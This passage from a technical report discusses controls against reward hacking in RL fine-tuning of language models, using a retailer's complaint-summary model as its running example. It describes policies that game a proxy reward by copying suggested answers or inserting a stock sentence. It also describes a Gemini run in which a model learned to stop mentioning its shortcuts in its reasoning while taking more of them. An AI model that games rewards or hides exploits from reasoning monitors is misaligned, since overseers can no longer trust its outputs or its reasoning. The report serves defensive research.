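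The highest rating among several checkpoints may be partly luck, so staff should rate the chosen checkpoint again on new complaints. Yu, Wang and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its average over 15 benchmarks, then reported its scores on the same benchmarks. This probably made all of their scores slightly too high, though it didn't favour any method over the others.

A modest number of human checks can be enough. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) compared ways of picking the best of nine checkpoints from each of several training runs on arithmetic. The checkpoint with the highest proxy reward fell short of the best one by 0.129 on average. With 64 checks of true answers, spread evenly over the checkpoints, the shortfall was 0.028. Concentrating the checks on the leading candidates did no better, at 0.032.

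If the retailer wants to continue training, it should first add the exploit to the probe set and penalise statements that the complaint does not support. It should then restart from step 600 or earlier, because the policy often writes the stock sentence by step 900.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Wang also used the arithmetic runs to compare several ways to limit gaming during training. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters solved problems with up to three operations. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from a predictor of correctness and half from agreeing with the classmate, so a policy could earn a high reward by copying. A program could also check the true answer, and Wang counted each check against the method that used it. The table gives averages over three runs per method.

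| Training reward | Answers checked | Best accuracy during training | Final accuracy | Final answers that match the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 81.8% | 31.8% | 99.7% |
| Proxy with ten times the KL penalty | 0 | 84.7% | 79.8% | 42.2% |
| Proxy, replaced by the true result where checked | 1,242 | 85.5% | 32.0% | 99.3% |
| Proxy, corrected with weighted checks | 1,263 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 32.2% |
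| True result only | 25,600 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 31.5% |

The stronger KL penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it, because a penalty does not correct the reward's faulty ranking. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training earlier.

Early stopping requires a trustworthy measure of quality but no change to the reward. Its benefit depends on how much the policy improves before it learns the exploit. In two of Wang's three runs with the proxy alone, the best checkpoint was the starting model, so stopping early would have prevented harm without producing any improvement. In the retailer's run, early stopping preserves a gain of 0.6 points. The retailer has to collect the ratings anyway, so early stopping should be its first control.

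### Paid checks on a sample of outputs

Wang's largest improvement came from checking 5% of the answers during training, but only when the training reward gave these checks the right weight. Let p be the proxy reward, q the true quality and ρ the probability of a check. An unchecked output gets p. A checked output gets

p + (q − p) / ρ

Suppose a copied answer is wrong, with a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true quality of 0. If ρ is 0.05, the output gets 0.9 when nobody checks it and 0.9 − 20 × 0.9 = −17.1 when someone does. The average is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 17.1 = 0, which equals the true quality. If the true result only replaces the proxy in 5% of cases, the average is 0.855. Copying still earns a high reward, which is why the third row of the table is as bad as the first.

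The corrected reward is right on average but varies a lot from one output to the next. Wang reduced this variation by updating the proxy with the results of earlier checks and by checking more often where the proxy was least reliable. With both changes, the final accuracy was 98.1%, practically the same as when every answer was checked. Training only on the checked answers, without the proxy, reached 97.5%, but learning was slower. The totals for checks exclude the 4,096 that Wang used to build the proxy.

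GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can cancel the correction's factor of 20. In a group with seven rewards of 0.9 and one of −17.1, the low reward gets an advantage of −2.65, as would any single low reward among seven equal ones. Wang used an algorithm that compares each output with the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. The retailer should turn the division off before using this correction.

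For a run with 25,600 summaries, a 5% sample means 1,280 checks. At one minute each, they would take staff about 21 hours, spread over the whole run because the results are needed before each update. A strong judge could make these checks instead, with staff reviewing some of its verdicts. Wang's checks were always right, but staff and judges can make mistakes. If their ratings share a bias with the cosine, the correction will preserve that bias.

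Despite these reservations, paid checks have the strongest evidence of any control that acts during training. They supply new information about quality, whereas a KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves. Moya and colleagues' experiment with copied hints also supports them, since checking a quarter of the accepted answers prevented the failure.

### Several labels and combined scores

Extra labels can remove the advantage of a vague summary if the reward is the similarity to the closest label, not the average similarity. In the earlier example, three summaries of a complaint were equally good, and a vague compromise had a similarity of 0.7 to each. If all three are labels and the reward is the highest similarity, each good summary scores 1 and the compromise scores 0.7. If the reward is the average similarity, each good summary scores 0.53 and the compromise scores higher, at 0.7.

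Evidence from training is weaker than this argument, since five labels per prompt did not beat the original single labels in Chang and colleagues' runs with BLEU. Extra labels are worth collecting if staff's summaries of the same complaint differ a lot. The retailer can check this by having two people independently summarise the same 50 complaints.

There is better evidence for combining scores, since adding a second metric fixed both the repeated hotel sentence and the repetitive image captions described earlier. A builder can check whether two scores make different mistakes by running the probe set on each separately. If the cosine and BLEU both rank the negated copy above the paraphrase, their average will too, and only a different kind of check, such as the gate, will help.

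### Pessimistic scoring

A pessimistic score subtracts a penalty from outputs on which the reward may be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate this unreliability with a second network. They train it on ordinary outputs to predict the numbers inside the reward model, so its predictions are accurate for familiar text and poor for unusual text. The adjusted score is

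pessimistic score = reward − λ · (prediction error)

They used this score to choose among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen answer was correct when there were 512 to choose from. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems.

| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
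| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Combining the reward with a penalty for unfamiliar answers improved results on every set, but on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer worked even better. This suggests that the reward model made results worse there, and that part of the gain comes from avoiding badly formed answers. In one example, the reward ranked a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. The answer also lacked the required format, which may be why the network scored it as unfamiliar.

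Nobody trained a policy on this score. Training would raise the probability of any unusual text that the network happened to predict well, which choosing among samples from a fixed model does not do. The retailer's main risks also come from familiar wording, such as "Customer accepts third visit" and the stock sentence about failed visits. Pessimism is therefore more promising against garbled or repetitive outputs than against fluent summaries with wrong facts.

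### Restricting the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict how training can change the model's parameters. They first run a few steps of supervised training on clean data and record how each parameter matrix changes. They then find the main directions of that change using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions ordered by size. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along the top 1, 5 or 10 directions.

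The method was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, with a loophole planted in the prompts. The true reward below was measured in tests without the loophole.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Top direction only | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Top 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
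| Top 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training ended in complete failure, while the restricted policies stayed close to their peaks. But the ordinary policy reached 0.505 before it failed, so stopping early would have given most of the same benefit. The restriction is more valuable when nobody can measure true quality often enough to know when to stop.

This is a preliminary study of one model and one loophole. The method is practical for the retailer because it has plenty of labels from which to estimate the directions. But those directions come from imitating staff summaries, and learning to write a stock sentence from the case files could involve the same directions. The restriction might then allow the exploit that appeared in the retailer's run.

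### Keeping penalties off the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before the final output, and this text sometimes reveals an exploit. For example, a policy might write that such files usually include a sentence about failed visits, and then add one. Penalising these remarks can teach the policy to stop making them while it keeps using the exploit.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent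 in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent.

If those features are a fair count of shortcuts, the total rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts even though the total had increased.

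The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reward no longer included the reasoning as input, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty suppressed them. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The retailer should therefore remove the reasoning before scoring, and apply the gate, the length penalty and any other penalties to the summary alone. GRPO will still change the reasoning along with the summary, but a summary that contains the stock sentence will get the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so the reward does not favour reasoning that leaves it out. Staff can read the reasoning for signs of an exploit and correct the reward accordingly, as long as what they find never becomes part of the score.

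### When to return to supervised fine-tuning

Some problems show up before any training. The labels may not support a usable similarity score if the reward still ranks negated copies above paraphrases after several repairs, if most groups contain no summary that passes the gate, or if the differences within groups are mostly due to wording. In any of these cases, the retailer should first improve the supervised model with more labels or a better learning rate.

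Other signs appear during the run. The clearest is that staff do not prefer any checkpoint to the best supervised model by more than the error in their ratings. That comparison should include a supervised model trained with as much compute as the reinforcement-learning run, because in several experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning did better only when compared with a short supervised run. Another sign is that quality falls whenever the KL penalty is weak enough for the policy to learn, which means the reward has little useful information left.

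Cost can also be the deciding factor. If a staff member needs four minutes to write a good summary, the 21 hours of paid checks could instead produce about 320 new labels. These may add little for a retailer that already has thousands, but new labels for the kinds of complaint the model handles worst could be more useful than checks on random outputs.

The work on the reward is still useful if the retailer returns to supervised training. The retailer can sample several summaries per complaint, discard those that fail the gate, have staff or a strong judge pick the best of the rest, and fine-tune the model on the chosen summaries. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that this would also cause little forgetting. A mistake in the gate can still let a bad summary into the training data, but staff can read the chosen summaries before fine-tuning.
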